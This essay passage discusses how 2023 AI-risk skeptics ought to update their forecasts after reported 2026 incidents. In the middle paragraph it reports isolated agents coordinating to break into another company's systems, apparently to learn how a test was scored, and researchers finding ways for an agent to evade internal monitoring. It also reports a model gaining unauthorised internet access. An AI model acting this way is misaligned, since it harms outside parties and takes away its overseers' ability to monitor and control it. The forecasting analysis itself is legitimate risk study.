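The skeptics of 2023 had said they would raise their forecasts about tenfold if METR or a similar group found that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at about 1%.

In 2026, investigators documented behaviour that resembles parts of this description. METR reported in August that hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had coordinated with one another during a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. In October, METR reported that it and Redwood Research had found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused work on its most capable models for part of September after one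 of them gained limited access to the internet.

These findings don't clearly meet the skeptics' full condition. Breaking into another company's computers is a way of acquiring resources, and avoiding a monitor would help a system evade shutdown. But METR did not report that the agents had copied themselves or survived an attempt to shut them down.

It would be harder to defend making no change at all. Part of a finding is still evidence, and people who had thought the whole of it 99% unlikely by 2030 should at least wonder about that figure when some of it turned up in 2026. On the other hand, several of the concerned participants of 2023 had expected such a finding to lower the risk by provoking a response, and there has been some response. OpenAI's pause is one example. The US government had already suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June, two days after the ninth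 LEAP wave closed. Median superforecasters and experts in that wave had both given a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. (The June order didn't count, because the models were already out.)

No published LEAP wave shows how superforecasters reacted to these incidents. The ninth wave, which included questions about catastrophe, ended before the break-in, and the tenth was about benefits. FRI's September forecasts came from AI models. Even a well-timed survey could miss the reaction, because a skeptic who gave the incidents a likelihood ratio of 2 would go only from 0.1% to 0.2%. The second wave had answers from 58 superforecasters, and in a sample that size, such a small change in the median could easily be noise. FRI would do better to ask the eleven skeptics of 2023 again and show them their old answers.
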